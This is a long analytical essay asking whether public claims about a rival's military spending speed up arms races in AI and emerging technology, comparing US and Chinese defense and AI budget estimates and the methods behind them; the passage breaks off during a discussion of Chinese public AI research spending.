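# Do claims about rivals' military spending speed up arms races in AI and emerging technology?

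## The question and what would count as an answer

On December 2, 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that China was spending more than $4 trillion on its armed forces, including subsidies. In the same post, he urged Congress to approve the $1.5 trillion military budget requested for fiscal year 2027, according to The Asian Age's *Need $1.5 Trillion Military Budget to Match China* (2026).

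American officials have made similar arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) for years. Paul Scharre collects several examples in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Michael Griffin, then an Under Secretary of Defense, called for more AI investment in 2018 and said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

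Checking Trump's figure for China's military spending is largely a matter of accounting. Crosscheck's *Trump Overstates China's Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026) puts it at 7 to 14 times any credible estimate. Whether such claims speed up the competition they describe is a separate and harder question, because a claim could have that effect or not, regardless of whether it is true.

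### Terms

Race framing means describing technology or arms policy as a contest with a rival that one side will win and the other lose. Trump gave an example on December 4 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, lawmakers and defense executives in California. He said that whoever wins the AI competition is "going to win before the year is done", according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026).

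Unlike that remark, a spending claim involves a sum of money. It is a public statement that a rival spends a certain amount, or as much as one's own side, on arms or technology. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* gives an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. One can state that estimate without any talk of winners. Politicians tend to combine spending claims with such talk, which makes it hard to tell which of the two influences an audience.

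An arms race is an unusually fast build-up by two or more rival states, in which each side's build-up drives the other's. Scharre takes his definition from a 1979 article by Michael D. Wallace, who put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. At 4.5 percent a budget doubles in about sixteen years, at 10 percent in about seven, and at 25 percent in about three. Wallace also required the growth to be simultaneous and to come from the military competition rather than unrelated domestic forces. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defense policies.

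These conditions separate an arms race from ordinary modernization. Under Wallace's definition, a state that replaces old equipment or adopts a new technology is not racing, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

Acceleration is a weaker notion than an arms race, and most of the evidence bears on it more directly. It means that spending or deployment grows faster than it would have without the claim. If a claim causes a budget to grow by 6 percent instead of 4, that is acceleration, though nobody would call it an arms race. A budget that grows by 15 percent shows no acceleration if it would have grown that much anyway. Acceleration is hard to establish because nobody can observe how much the budget would have grown without the claim.

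### Is there an arms race in military AI?

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that AI competition is not an arms race. He granted that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but argued that AI spending does not qualify. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defense budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion. Adding private investment would give a much larger figure, but most of that money does not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race. He also objected to the category itself, arguing that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than it resembles a missile.

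He still held this view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. He put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget and said the contest with China was about adoption, and which country's military culture can make good use of the technology.

The argument from budget share is incomplete because Wallace's test concerns growth, and a share is not a growth rate. An item that makes up 0.7 percent of a budget adds only 0.7 percentage points to the budget's growth in a year when it doubles, so AI could not by itself have pushed American military spending from a normal growth rate to an abnormal one in 2020. But AI spending itself could have been growing by 5 percent or by 100 percent, and the share is compatible with either.

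The budgets of 2026 weaken the argument further. The 2027 request of $1.5 trillion includes $58.5 billion, or 3.9 percent, for AI and battlefield command networks. Doubling an item of that size would add nearly as much to the total as a normal year's growth. The $58.5 billion is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which covers only research and development, because it includes networks that a military would want without AI. Even so, average growth in AI spending since 2020 would be at least 10 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, unless AI makes up less than about a sixth of the $58.5 billion.

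The total Trump requested is also 50 percent above the $1 trillion he said he signed for the previous year, according to Prokerala's *Trump cites China in $1.5 trillion defence push* (2026). If Congress approved the full request, growth in American military spending would be several times Wallace's threshold.

That still would not make an arms race on his definition. The $1.5 trillion is a request, and Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, take control in January. Growth in American spending also doesn't show how fast Chinese spending is growing. And part of the increase has little to do with China. The Asian Age connects the request to the wars in Iran and Ukraine, which ran down American stocks of precision weapons and interceptors, and $52.9 billion of it is for critical munitions. The description "too small to count" was fair in 2021 and is doubtful now, but it is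 still unclear whether Wallace's conditions about simultaneity and cause are met.

Another reply to Scharre is that he measured the wrong thing, because states can race to adopt or discover a technology without abnormal military budgets. His testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee gives this reply some support. He said the Defense Department controlled 36 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and 3 percent by the time of his testimony. If most research happens outside the military, defense budgets are a poor measure of a research race.

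Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. They often prefer "technology race", which they allow could include an arms race in military applications.

Scharre accepts much of this. He describes a possible "arms race in speed", in which each military automates its decisions because the other has. He thinks "security dilemma" fits AI competition better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. He also worries about militaries that skip testing because they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of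 an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a rival, so the example shows that haste can be dangerous, but not that race talk causes it. It also shows why acceleration has to cover deployment as well as money, since a program can speed up by dropping tests without raising its budget.

### From a claim to a faster race

The idea that spending claims cause racing is really an idea about a chain of events, with five links:

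1. A politician, official, analyst or company makes a spending claim.
2. People with influence over the budget believe it.
3. The claimant's government spends more than it would have.
4. The rival notices and responds.
5. Claimants use the response as material for new claims.

Acceleration on the claimant's side requires only the first three, but a self-reinforcing race requires all five. Each of the five needs its own evidence.

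Claims are easy to document because speeches and posts carry dates, which can show whether a claim came before a spending decision. Crosscheck pointed out that the $1.5 trillion request was already eight months old when Trump posted his $4 trillion figure. The post therefore cannot have caused the request, though it could still affect what Congress does with it. If claims were equally common in years of fast and slow spending growth, they could hardly explain the difference between those years.

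Surveys and experiments can measure belief. A survey can measure how many people think China outspends the United States, and an experiment that shows the claim to a randomly chosen half of its participants can test whether it changes their minds. But results from the general public may not apply to officials who read classified estimates, since they may give a president's post no weight. Spending can also change without officials believing the claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that government officials and AI firms use the arms race narrative strategically to hold off regulation. Similarly, a legislator who wants a shipyard contract can repeat a figure that he privately doubts. Disbelief among officials would therefore make a claim less likely to affect spending, but it could still do so if voters found it plausible.

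The effect on the claimant's own budget is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the budget would have been without the claim. Good evidence would be a plan that changed after the claim, with records showing that the people who changed it gave the claim as their reason. Comparing programs that the claim covered with similar programs that it did not cover would also help. If a government fixed its plan before the claim, and the legislature passed it unaltered and would have done so anyway, then the claim did not change the budget and could not have sped up an arms race through it.

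To judge a rival's response, we have to separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the weapons. Chinese planners might react to American speeches, or they might react only to what the Pentagon buys, in which case the claims matter only through the money they raised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Chinese planning documents that cite American claims would support this prediction, as would changes in Chinese programs soon after the claims. A Chinese build-up that kept to a schedule set years before would count against it.

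The last link runs from the rival's behavior back to new claims about its spending, and a good time to test it is when the rival slows down. If the claims then become rarer, the rival's behavior was prompting them. If they continue as before, the cause is domestic, such as an election or a company's need for contracts.

### Why two rising budgets prove none of this

Suppose American and Chinese military spending both grow by 8 percent a year for a decade, and talk of a race increases too. This pattern is consistent with the chain, but also with at least three other explanations.

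One alternative explanation is that both rivals are responding to a common cause. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities on the battlefield and helping them spread. Their judgment is qualitative and covers the direction of the effect, not its size. For example, two militaries that watched drones being used in Ukraine might both buy drones even if neither government had ever mentioned the other.

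Another is reverse causation. A government may decide on a larger budget and then look for a justification, so that the spending leads to the claims. The order of events in 2026 is consistent with this, since the request was in place months before the $4 trillion figure.

The third is a real threat. Suppose China builds up its military for reasons of its own. American intelligence notices, officials describe it in public, and Congress votes more money. The build-up has then caused both the claim and the spending, so the two will rise together even if Congress would have voted the same sum after a closed briefing.

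This last possibility makes false claims more useful as evidence than true ones. If the rival's build-up did not exist, it cannot have caused the response. The government may still have wanted the money for other reasons, so higher spending after a false claim suggests, but does not prove, that the claim caused it.

### Two positions

People who have thought hard about these claims disagree about which mistake is worse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that race rhetoric is dangerous even without an actual race, because it could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. They look for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration, though they also say the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead in AI. Scharre's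 *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argues that the "AI arms race" narrative rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new risks. Both works make arguments about what could happen, without measuring whether race talk has changed a budget or a testing schedule.

Some critics go further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the story of a US-China race for dominance in significant regards "a fiction", promoted largely by people who stand to gain from it. According to the passage, the real race to build human-level AI is between mostly American companies. A company that profits from a warning has a reason to exaggerate, but the warning may still be correct.

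Others argue that the warnings report a real build-up and that silence is the greater danger. Trump told the Reagan forum that China was engaged in "the largest and most consequential defense build-up in modern times". The Long Term Strategy Group makes a more careful case. Its researchers acknowledge that the United States spends far more on defense overall, but they find that on equipment "US spending slowed while PLA spending accelerated", as quoted in *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). Factories for missiles and ships take years to build, so a late warning is of little use. An elected legislature can also hardly hold a public vote to fund defenses against a danger that nobody has described to it. This is probably the more common view among professionals, since Scharre conceded to TIME that his worry about accidents is a minority one in a national-security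 establishment that "tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

Some writers hold parts of both views. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, grant that the people warning about China are partly right, but reject an arms race approach in favor of a mix of competition and cooperation. Scharre (2026) denies that military AI is an arms race, but warns that the United States is losing its technological dominance as drones and AI spread to its rivals.

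The answer depends on how much of the rival's build-up is a response to what the claimant says and does. If Beijing would buy the same ships and drones whatever Washington said, a public warning does not add to the build-up and may prevent a defeat. If Beijing buys partly in response to Washington, the warning helps cause some of the build-up it describes, and an inflated figure contributes more than an accurate one.

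## Comparing total military budgets

For 2026 the Chinese government announced a defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan. That is $277 billion or more than $450 billion, depending on how one converts the yuan, and the total is higher still if one counts military spending that the announced budget leaves out. People can therefore quote very different figures for China without lying or being mistaken. But many spending claims go wrong by using a figure that measures one thing as if it measured another.

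### What the announced budget leaves out

*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (ChinaPower Project, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2015, updated September 2026) converts China's announced 2026 military budget of 1.91 trillion yuan to $276.7 billion. This is the only figure that comes from the Chinese government, which makes it a good minimum, but it probably doesn't cover all military spending. The Pentagon described a "broad consensus" that the announced budget omits some spending, according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025).

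The items missing from China's announced military budget include the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force for domestic security), the coast guard, part of military pensions and family support, and some military research. In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimate that such items totaled about 726 billion yuan in 2024, on top of the announced 1,670 billion. Pensions and research made up most of the 726 billion.

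Some of these estimates are rough. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* puts the budget of the People's Armed Police at $45 billion in 2022, while Fravel and colleagues estimate $25.5 billion for 2024 at market exchange rates. Military research spending is even harder to estimate because Beijing publishes no budget documents for it. According to National Review, past researchers estimated that about half of the central government's research money went to undisclosed agencies, which they took to be mostly military.

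Two institutes that track military spending worldwide add their own estimates of the items missing from China's official budget. For 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated total spending at $335.5 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) at $341 billion, both a little over a third above the official figure. The totals are close, but this only weakly confirms them, because both institutes are trying to fill the same gaps from the same limited Chinese data.

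In 2025 the Pentagon said that China's real military spending might be 32 to 63 percent above the announced budget, which for 2026 would mean $365 billion to $451 billion. A range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but this kind of range can mix uncertainty about hidden spending with uncertainty about currency conversion. The previous year's range, $330 billion to $450 billion, covered both market exchange rates and purchasing power, according to Bertuca (2024), in *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*. Some of the gap between the announced budget and the top of that range therefore came from the conversion, not from hidden spending.

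The Pentagon's estimates used to differ much more from Beijing's figures. In 2002 it said China's actual spending might be more than four times the announced budget. The ChinaPower Project suggests the official figures may have become more accurate since then. The Pentagon also changed its method. Fravel and colleagues note that its reports in the early 2000s referred to a single purchasing-power rate for the whole Chinese economy. In 2005, such a rate would have multiplied any Chinese budget by 2.4, even before hidden spending was added.

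### From yuan to dollars

The market exchange rate is the price at which people trade one currency for another. It is public, and it is the right rate for whatever China buys abroad, such as foreign aircraft engines. But it changes for reasons unrelated to the military. China's announced budget rose by about 7 percent in yuan from 2025 to 2026. In dollars, at the rates on the two announcement days, it rose by 13 percent, from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion. Almost half of the dollar increase came from a stronger yuan rather than a larger budget in yuan.

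Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that reflects what money buys in each country. The World Bank's 2017 price survey found that, averaged over the whole economy, 4.2 yuan bought in China what one dollar bought in the United States. The market rate was about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so a yuan bought 1.6 times as much as that rate implied, mainly because lower wages in China make things that take a lot of local labor cheaper. The comparison works well for goods that are much the same everywhere, such as rice or T-shirts, but badly for fighter aircraft.

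The same survey found that some things cost more in China. For machinery and equipment the rate was 9.3 yuan to the dollar, so a yuan bought only about 70% as much as the market rate implied. That seems odd for a country that exports so many manufactured goods. Fravel and colleagues attribute the higher prices to China's reliance on imported components and machine tools, to tariffs and sanctions, and to the cost of learning to make advanced products at home.

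A military PPP is meant to solve this problem by using the prices of what armed forces buy. Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, estimated a 2019 rate for Chinese military labor of 1.2 yuan to the dollar, based indirectly on the share of wages in national income and an adjustment for workers' skills. At that rate, a yuan spent on soldiers goes more than five times as far as the market rate implies. Fravel and colleagues compared pay scales instead. An American sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese counterpart about 7,300 yuan, which gives 2.7 yuan to the dollar and less than half the advantage that Robertson found. One rank is weak evidence for a whole army, and neither salary includes housing or benefits, but these are actual wages. Robertson lowered his own estimates in 2022 and 2023, bringing them closer to those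 of SIPRI and IISS. His critics complain that the revisions got less attention than the original.

For their own estimate, Fravel and colleagues use one rate for personnel, another for operations and training, and the World Bank's rate of 9.3 for equipment. The table applies these rates to the 2024 budget. For comparison, its last column uses the World Bank's economy-wide rate of 4.2 for everything.

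| China, 2024 | Market rate | Separate rates for pay, operations and equipment | Economy-wide PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced budget (1.67 trillion yuan) | $232 billion | $321 billion | $398 billion |
| With off-budget items (2.40 trillion yuan) | $333 billion | $471 billion | $570 billion |

The figures all cover the same armed forces in the same year, but the highest is about two and a half times the lowest.

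### Pricing a rival's forces at home

Analysts can also compare militaries in money terms without using the rival's budget. During the Cold War, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no usable national data on Soviet military spending, so its analysts counted Soviet weapons, troops and activities, and estimated what each would cost in the United States. The result, called a dollar-cost estimate, is what the United States would have to pay for the same forces. This is useful to know, but people easily mistake it for what the rival spends.

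An invented example shows why that matters. Country A has 1 million soldiers, who cost $100,000 each, and 5,000 missiles at $10 million each. Country B has 2 million soldiers at $20,000 each and 500 missiles at $20 million each. A spends $150 billion and B spends $50 billion. Now price both forces at the same country's prices:

| | A's forces | B's forces | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's prices | $150 billion | $205 billion | 137 percent |
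| At B's prices | $120 billion | $50 billion | 42 percent |

Even if both do the arithmetic correctly, an analyst in A who uses A's prices will report that B is ahead by more than a third, and an analyst in B who uses B's prices will report that A has more than twice B's strength.

Each side's home prices make the other side's spending look bigger because countries tend to buy more of what is cheap for them. B has a large army because its soldiers cost little, and valuing those soldiers at A's wages turns them into a $200 billion item. If B had to pay such wages, it would have a smaller army. Economists call this the index number problem. A common compromise is to take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which here puts B at 75 percent of A, but this is only a convention and doesn't predict which army would win.

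The economist Franklyn Holzman made this criticism of the CIA in a 1980 article in the journal *International Security*, when the agency's dollar figures showed the Soviet Union well ahead. He argued that part of the lead came from pricing a huge conscript army at the pay of American volunteers. The CIA knew about the problem and also compared the budgets in rubles, which showed a smaller Soviet lead. Holzman thought this comparison was skewed too, because its ruble prices were too low for advanced American equipment that Soviet industry could hardly have made. In the invented example, this would be like pricing A's missiles at $20 million in B when B would have to pay $100 million. Other critics, including Team B, a panel of outside experts that reviewed the CIA's Soviet estimates in 1976, thought the agency's picture was too mild.

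The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* urges the US government to train economists to estimate China's military spending, as an earlier generation did for the Soviet Union, and to publish the results. The case for doing this is weaker for China's total budget than it was for the Soviet one, because China publishes much of its spending in yuan, but it is stronger for weapons, because China does not publish detailed prices for military goods.

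### The $700 billion dispute

In April 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, estimated that China's 2022 military budget had the buying power of $711 billion, compared with an American budget of $742 billion that year. Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* quotes her explanation that the figure combines "economic adjustments" with spending that Beijing does not count. In her report, which cdrsalamander's *Keeping an Eye on the Long Game* excerpts, she calls the figure "only a rough estimate". A colleague of hers was less cautious, writing in The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around* that even the Pentagon's figure of roughly $450 billion was likely very low.

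Senator Dan Sullivan said in 2023, before Eaglen's report, that China's spending was "probably close to about $700 billion". In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that the Russian and Chinese budgets together exceeded the American one "if all the cards are put on the table".

Fravel and colleagues objected that estimates of this size add off-budget items to China's total but leave similar items out of the American one. The $742 billion, for example, is the Pentagon's budget, but the United States also pays for veterans through a separate department, which cost $369 billion in 2024, and for its coast guard through another. Counting such items for both countries puts American spending in 2024 at $1,229 billion to $1,319 billion and Chinese spending at $471 billion, which is 36 to 38 percent of the American total. Off-budget items make up about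 30 percent of the Chinese total and 31 to 36 percent of the American, so China hardly differs from the United States in how much of its military spending it keeps off the main budget.

The other error is in how some of the high estimates convert Chinese spending. They use a special low rate for wages, then apply the economy-wide rate to everything else, including advanced weapons, where China may have no price advantage. The paper also questions whether a two-year Chinese conscript is equivalent to an American professional. If higher American pay buys more skill, a PPP rate for soldiers treats some of the difference in quality as a difference in price.

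The rate for converting equipment spending is a weak point in their own method. The World Bank's equipment category covers mining machines, computers and motor vehicles, not warships and missiles, and its prices date from 2017. They acknowledge that one could argue for using the market rate instead. If half of the announced 2024 budget went on equipment, converting that half at the market rate would add about $26 billion to their total. Converting it at the economy-wide rate of 4.2, which also reflects the prices of services such as haircuts, would add about $109 billion. The total would then be $580 billion, still less than half of comparable American spending, so their conclusion would hold even if they were badly wrong about equipment prices.

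They also argue that China lacks the forces that $700 billion a year should buy. Using 2022 data, they find that the United States had more than twice as many modern combat aircraft as China, more than twice the naval tonnage and about two and a half times as many missile launch cells on ships. This argument is weaker than the one about accounting, because forces accumulate over decades and a country that started far behind could outspend its rival for years before it caught up. Eaglen's report gives China's average budget growth as 9 percent a year over 28 years, which would mean that spending was about eleven times as high at the end as at the start.

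Still, the critics have the stronger case. *Reality Check*, a separate study for Brown University's Costs of War project, adjusted for purchasing power and counted a wide range of military activities. It estimated China's 2022 spending at $292 billion to $476 billion, well below $711 billion. The ratio of Chinese to US spending hardly changes if both countries' totals leave out the purchasing-power adjustment and the wider count. SIPRI's totals for 2025, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*, are $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China, or 35 percent of the US total.

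A 2023 Senate bill, the China Defense Spending Transparency Act, would also have required one-sided counting. According to Fravel and colleagues, officials would have had to count civilian technology programs with military uses for China but not for the United States, and leave out most American veterans' benefits. In an article for the MIT Security Studies Program's *China's Defense Spending*, they warn that underestimating a threat can leave a country unprepared, while overestimating it "can fuel spirals of security competition". They offer this as a reason for care and do not test whether it has happened.

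### How fast is Chinese spending growing?

Wallace's definition of an arms race depends on how fast budgets grow, so the choice of conversion method matters less when applying it. An analyst who uses the same exaggerated conversion rate for every year will overstate the totals but get the growth rate right.

According to the Pentagon, China's announced military budget grew 5.2 percent after inflation from 2023 to 2024. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says that the announced budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year in power, which works out to about 6 percent a year. That rate is a little above Wallace's range for normal growth and well below his 10 percent threshold for an arms race.

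In *China Isn't Just Spending More, It's Spending Smarter*, Robertson and Beaver (2024) find that China's real military spending has tripled since 2000, while its real spending on equipment has risen nearly eightfold. Total spending has therefore grown about 5 percent a year and equipment spending 9 to 10 percent. The equipment rate is close to Wallace's threshold, although he meant it for whole budgets. They also find that China's equipment budget has grown six percentage points a year faster than American procurement.

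Eaglen's comparison of growth rates is less useful because it covers different periods. Her report compares China's average of 9 percent over 28 years with the Pentagon's average of 0.8 percent over a decade.

### Does China buy more equipment than the Pentagon?

The Long Term Strategy Group's estimate that China spent $158 billion in 2024, made public on December 4, covers only procurement, the part of a military budget that buys equipment. The Pentagon spent $152 billion on procurement that year, according to *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (Noude, 2026). By the same count, China overtook the United States in 2022, spending $3 billion more.

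Jackie Deal, who founded the consultancy, says its researchers estimated what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's. This is dollar costing applied only to equipment. The evidence for the quantities includes satellite images that show a Chengdu aircraft plant expanding between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter.

Leaving out soldiers removes the largest source of bias in dollar costing, which is pricing Chinese troops at American wages. In the invented example, B's missiles are worth a tenth of A's at either country's prices. Some bias can remain if a country mostly buys the weapons it makes comparatively cheaply. If China can build ships cheaply but has trouble making jet engines, it will tend to buy ships, and American shipyard prices will make its purchases look expensive.

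The result also depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". In the 2022 data that Fravel and colleagues use, each country has 53 attack submarines. All the American ones are nuclear-powered, while all but six of the Chinese ones run on diesel, and the Chinese fleet has about a third of the American tonnage. An analyst who priced the Chinese submarines like American ones would greatly overstate China's spending. There is no sign that the Long Term Strategy Group made this mistake, but it must have made hundreds of smaller such judgments, and the $6 billion lead it found is only 4 percent of the American figure. It is safer to conclude that the two countries bought roughly equal amounts of equipment in 2024, measured at American prices.

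The estimate does not measure what China paid. At the market exchange rate, $158 billion would be 68 percent of the announced budget for that year, leaving little for pay, training, fuel and repairs.

Procurement also leaves out most of what a military costs. The Pentagon spends more on operations, maintenance and existing equipment than on new weapons. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* (2025) lists requests of $205.2 billion for procurement and, separately, about $179 billion for research, development and testing. The procurement request is well above the $158 billion for China in 2024, so the Chinese lead may be temporary, depending on what Congress approved and how fast Chinese purchases grew.

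A country's arsenal also includes weapons bought in earlier years. The consultancy's researchers point out that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships. The United States still has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three, and according to Noury the Pentagon expects China to have nine by 2035. The researchers warn that if this trend continues, the US military will eventually face a better-armed opponent, which could be true even though the United States is ahead today.

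Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, represents the critics in the news coverage. He called threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, "a major problem in evaluating China's military capabilities". But the quotation comes from a June 2022 paper, more than four years before the estimate appeared, so it is a general warning about the field rather than an assessment of this estimate. Noude also reports that other researchers object to PPP comparisons and consider the estimates of Chinese spending inflated.

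Deal replied, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*, that the study did not convert Chinese spending into dollars. This answers the PPP objection well, which matters in her case because Fravel and colleagues list a 2021 article of hers among those that drew on Robertson's early figures. Her reply does not address Holzman's objection, which applies to dollar costing itself, or the question of which systems are comparable. To settle those issues, other analysts would need the list of systems and the price the researchers gave each.

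A politician could cite the study as reasonable evidence that China now buys about as much military equipment as the United States, but not that China outspends the United States on defense. The study itself says the second claim is wrong.

### The $4 trillion figure

Bangura (2026) noted in *Trump pushes for $1.5 trillion defense budget amid bipartisan pushback* that Trump gave no evidence for his claim that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. The table compares that figure with the estimates above.

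| Estimate of China's military spending | Amount | $4 trillion is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Announced budget, 2026 | $277 billion | 14 |
| SIPRI, 2025 | $336 billion | 12 |
| IISS, 2025 | $341 billion | 12 |
| Pentagon's range, applied to 2026 | $365–451 billion | 9–11 |
| Fravel and colleagues, 2024 | $471 billion | 8 |
| Eaglen, 2022 | $711 billion | 6 |

The figures are for different years, but that explains little of the difference between them. If Eaglen's figure had grown by 9 percent a year since 2022, it would now be about $1 trillion. Multiplying the 2026 budget by four, as the Pentagon might have done in 2002, gives $1.1 trillion.

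The size of China's economy rules out the $4 trillion figure more directly. China's gross domestic product (GDP) is about 140 trillion yuan, or roughly $20 trillion at the market exchange rate, so $4 trillion would be a fifth of GDP. The announced budget is about 1.4 percent. At the purchasing power parity rate of 4.2 yuan to the dollar, the economy is worth about $33 trillion, and $4 trillion would still be 12 percent of it.

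China subsidizes industries that matter to its military, and some of that money belongs in a broad count. But the subsidies would have to total about $3.5 trillion a year to close the gap with the estimate of Fravel and colleagues. The Department of War reports that the latest phase of China's main semiconductor fund, which began in 2024, provides $47.5 billion. Counting all of that as one year's military spending would close a little over 1 percent of the gap. Anyone who counts industrial subsidies for China would also have to count them for the United States.

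Four trillion *yuan* would be about $580 billion, which is high but within the range of published estimates. Nothing in the post suggests that Trump meant yuan, and he compared the figure with a request in dollars.

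## Comparing spending on AI, robotics and quantum technology

China announces a total military budget every year, which gives outside estimates an official starting point, but there is no official figure for its military spending on AI, robotics or quantum technology. Even estimates of American spending vary widely, although the Pentagon publishes its budget in detail. In March 2019 Bloomberg Government reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, while other analysts put its AI spending that year as low as $800 million.

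Disputes about total budgets mostly concern off-budget items and exchange rates. Claims about technology often have a more basic problem because the quoted figure isn't spending. It may be an industry's sales target or an investment fund's fundraising target.

### Why technology spending is hard to count

AI is usually part of a larger system. A surveillance drone that recognizes vehicles consists of an airframe, a camera, radios and software, and it needs a trained crew. Counting the whole drone as AI spending gives a far larger figure than counting only the software, and budgets rarely separate the two. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022, gave no figure for 2023, and requested $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Fox News. Those requests alone don't show whether the Pentagon was doubling its AI work or labeling more of its existing work as AI.

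Definitions are no clearer in China. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) note that Chinese defense engineers often mix up the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems. A remotely piloted drone may therefore appear in the records as an "intelligent" machine.

Secrecy hides some of the spending. Fedasiuk and his coauthors collected 66,207 procurement notices that the PLA and Chinese state-owned arms companies issued in 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret, and the most expensive programs may not have appeared in the notices at all.

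Most technology spending is also private. Companies accounted for 77.4 percent of China's research and development spending in 2025, according to *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that the Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about 50 times CSET's highest figure for Chinese military AI spending, $2.7 billion in 2018. Even if military AI spending has grown tenfold since then, the companies would still spend about five times as much.

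Some of that private money pays for technology with military uses, because an army can buy the same image-recognition software as a shop. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) makes an extreme version of this argument: "All AI is military AI." But if China's private spending counts, American private spending must count too, and this makes the United States look further ahead, because Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at only 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

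Chinese policy encourages the military use of private technology, under the name "military-civil fusion", and Fedasiuk and his coauthors found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. If Beijing has more power than Washington to put private technology to military use, that would justify giving Chinese private spending more weight than American. But to make the two countries equal, a dollar of Chinese private spending would have to be worth five to seven times as much to the military as an American one, and nobody has shown a difference close to that large.

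### How much does the Chinese government spend on AI research?

In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020, which would have required growth of 80 percent a year. She did not say that she meant government money or research, and her method is not public. A year later, an article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020, although the first figure was for a whole country's spending and the second was for one department's research budget.

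Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made the first of CSET's estimates. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which show 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of public spending on civilian research and development. The accounts don't list AI spending separately, so Acharya and Arnold estimated its share from programs that publish descriptions of their projects.

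The estimate for basic research uses grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. A keyword search found 1,268 AI-related grants, which received 3.1 percent of the money. In the foundation's own statistics, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. The resulting estimate of AI's share is 1 to 3 percent.

The estimate for applied research and development is based on 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 projects. Of these, 22 were about AI by a strict standard, and 85 by a generous one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. The calls gave no budgets for single projects, so the estimate assumes that projects within a program got equal shares. That put AI at 3 to 13 percent of the money. The upper figure was then lowered to 10 percent because many of the projects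 that met only the generous standard would mostly pay for hardware.

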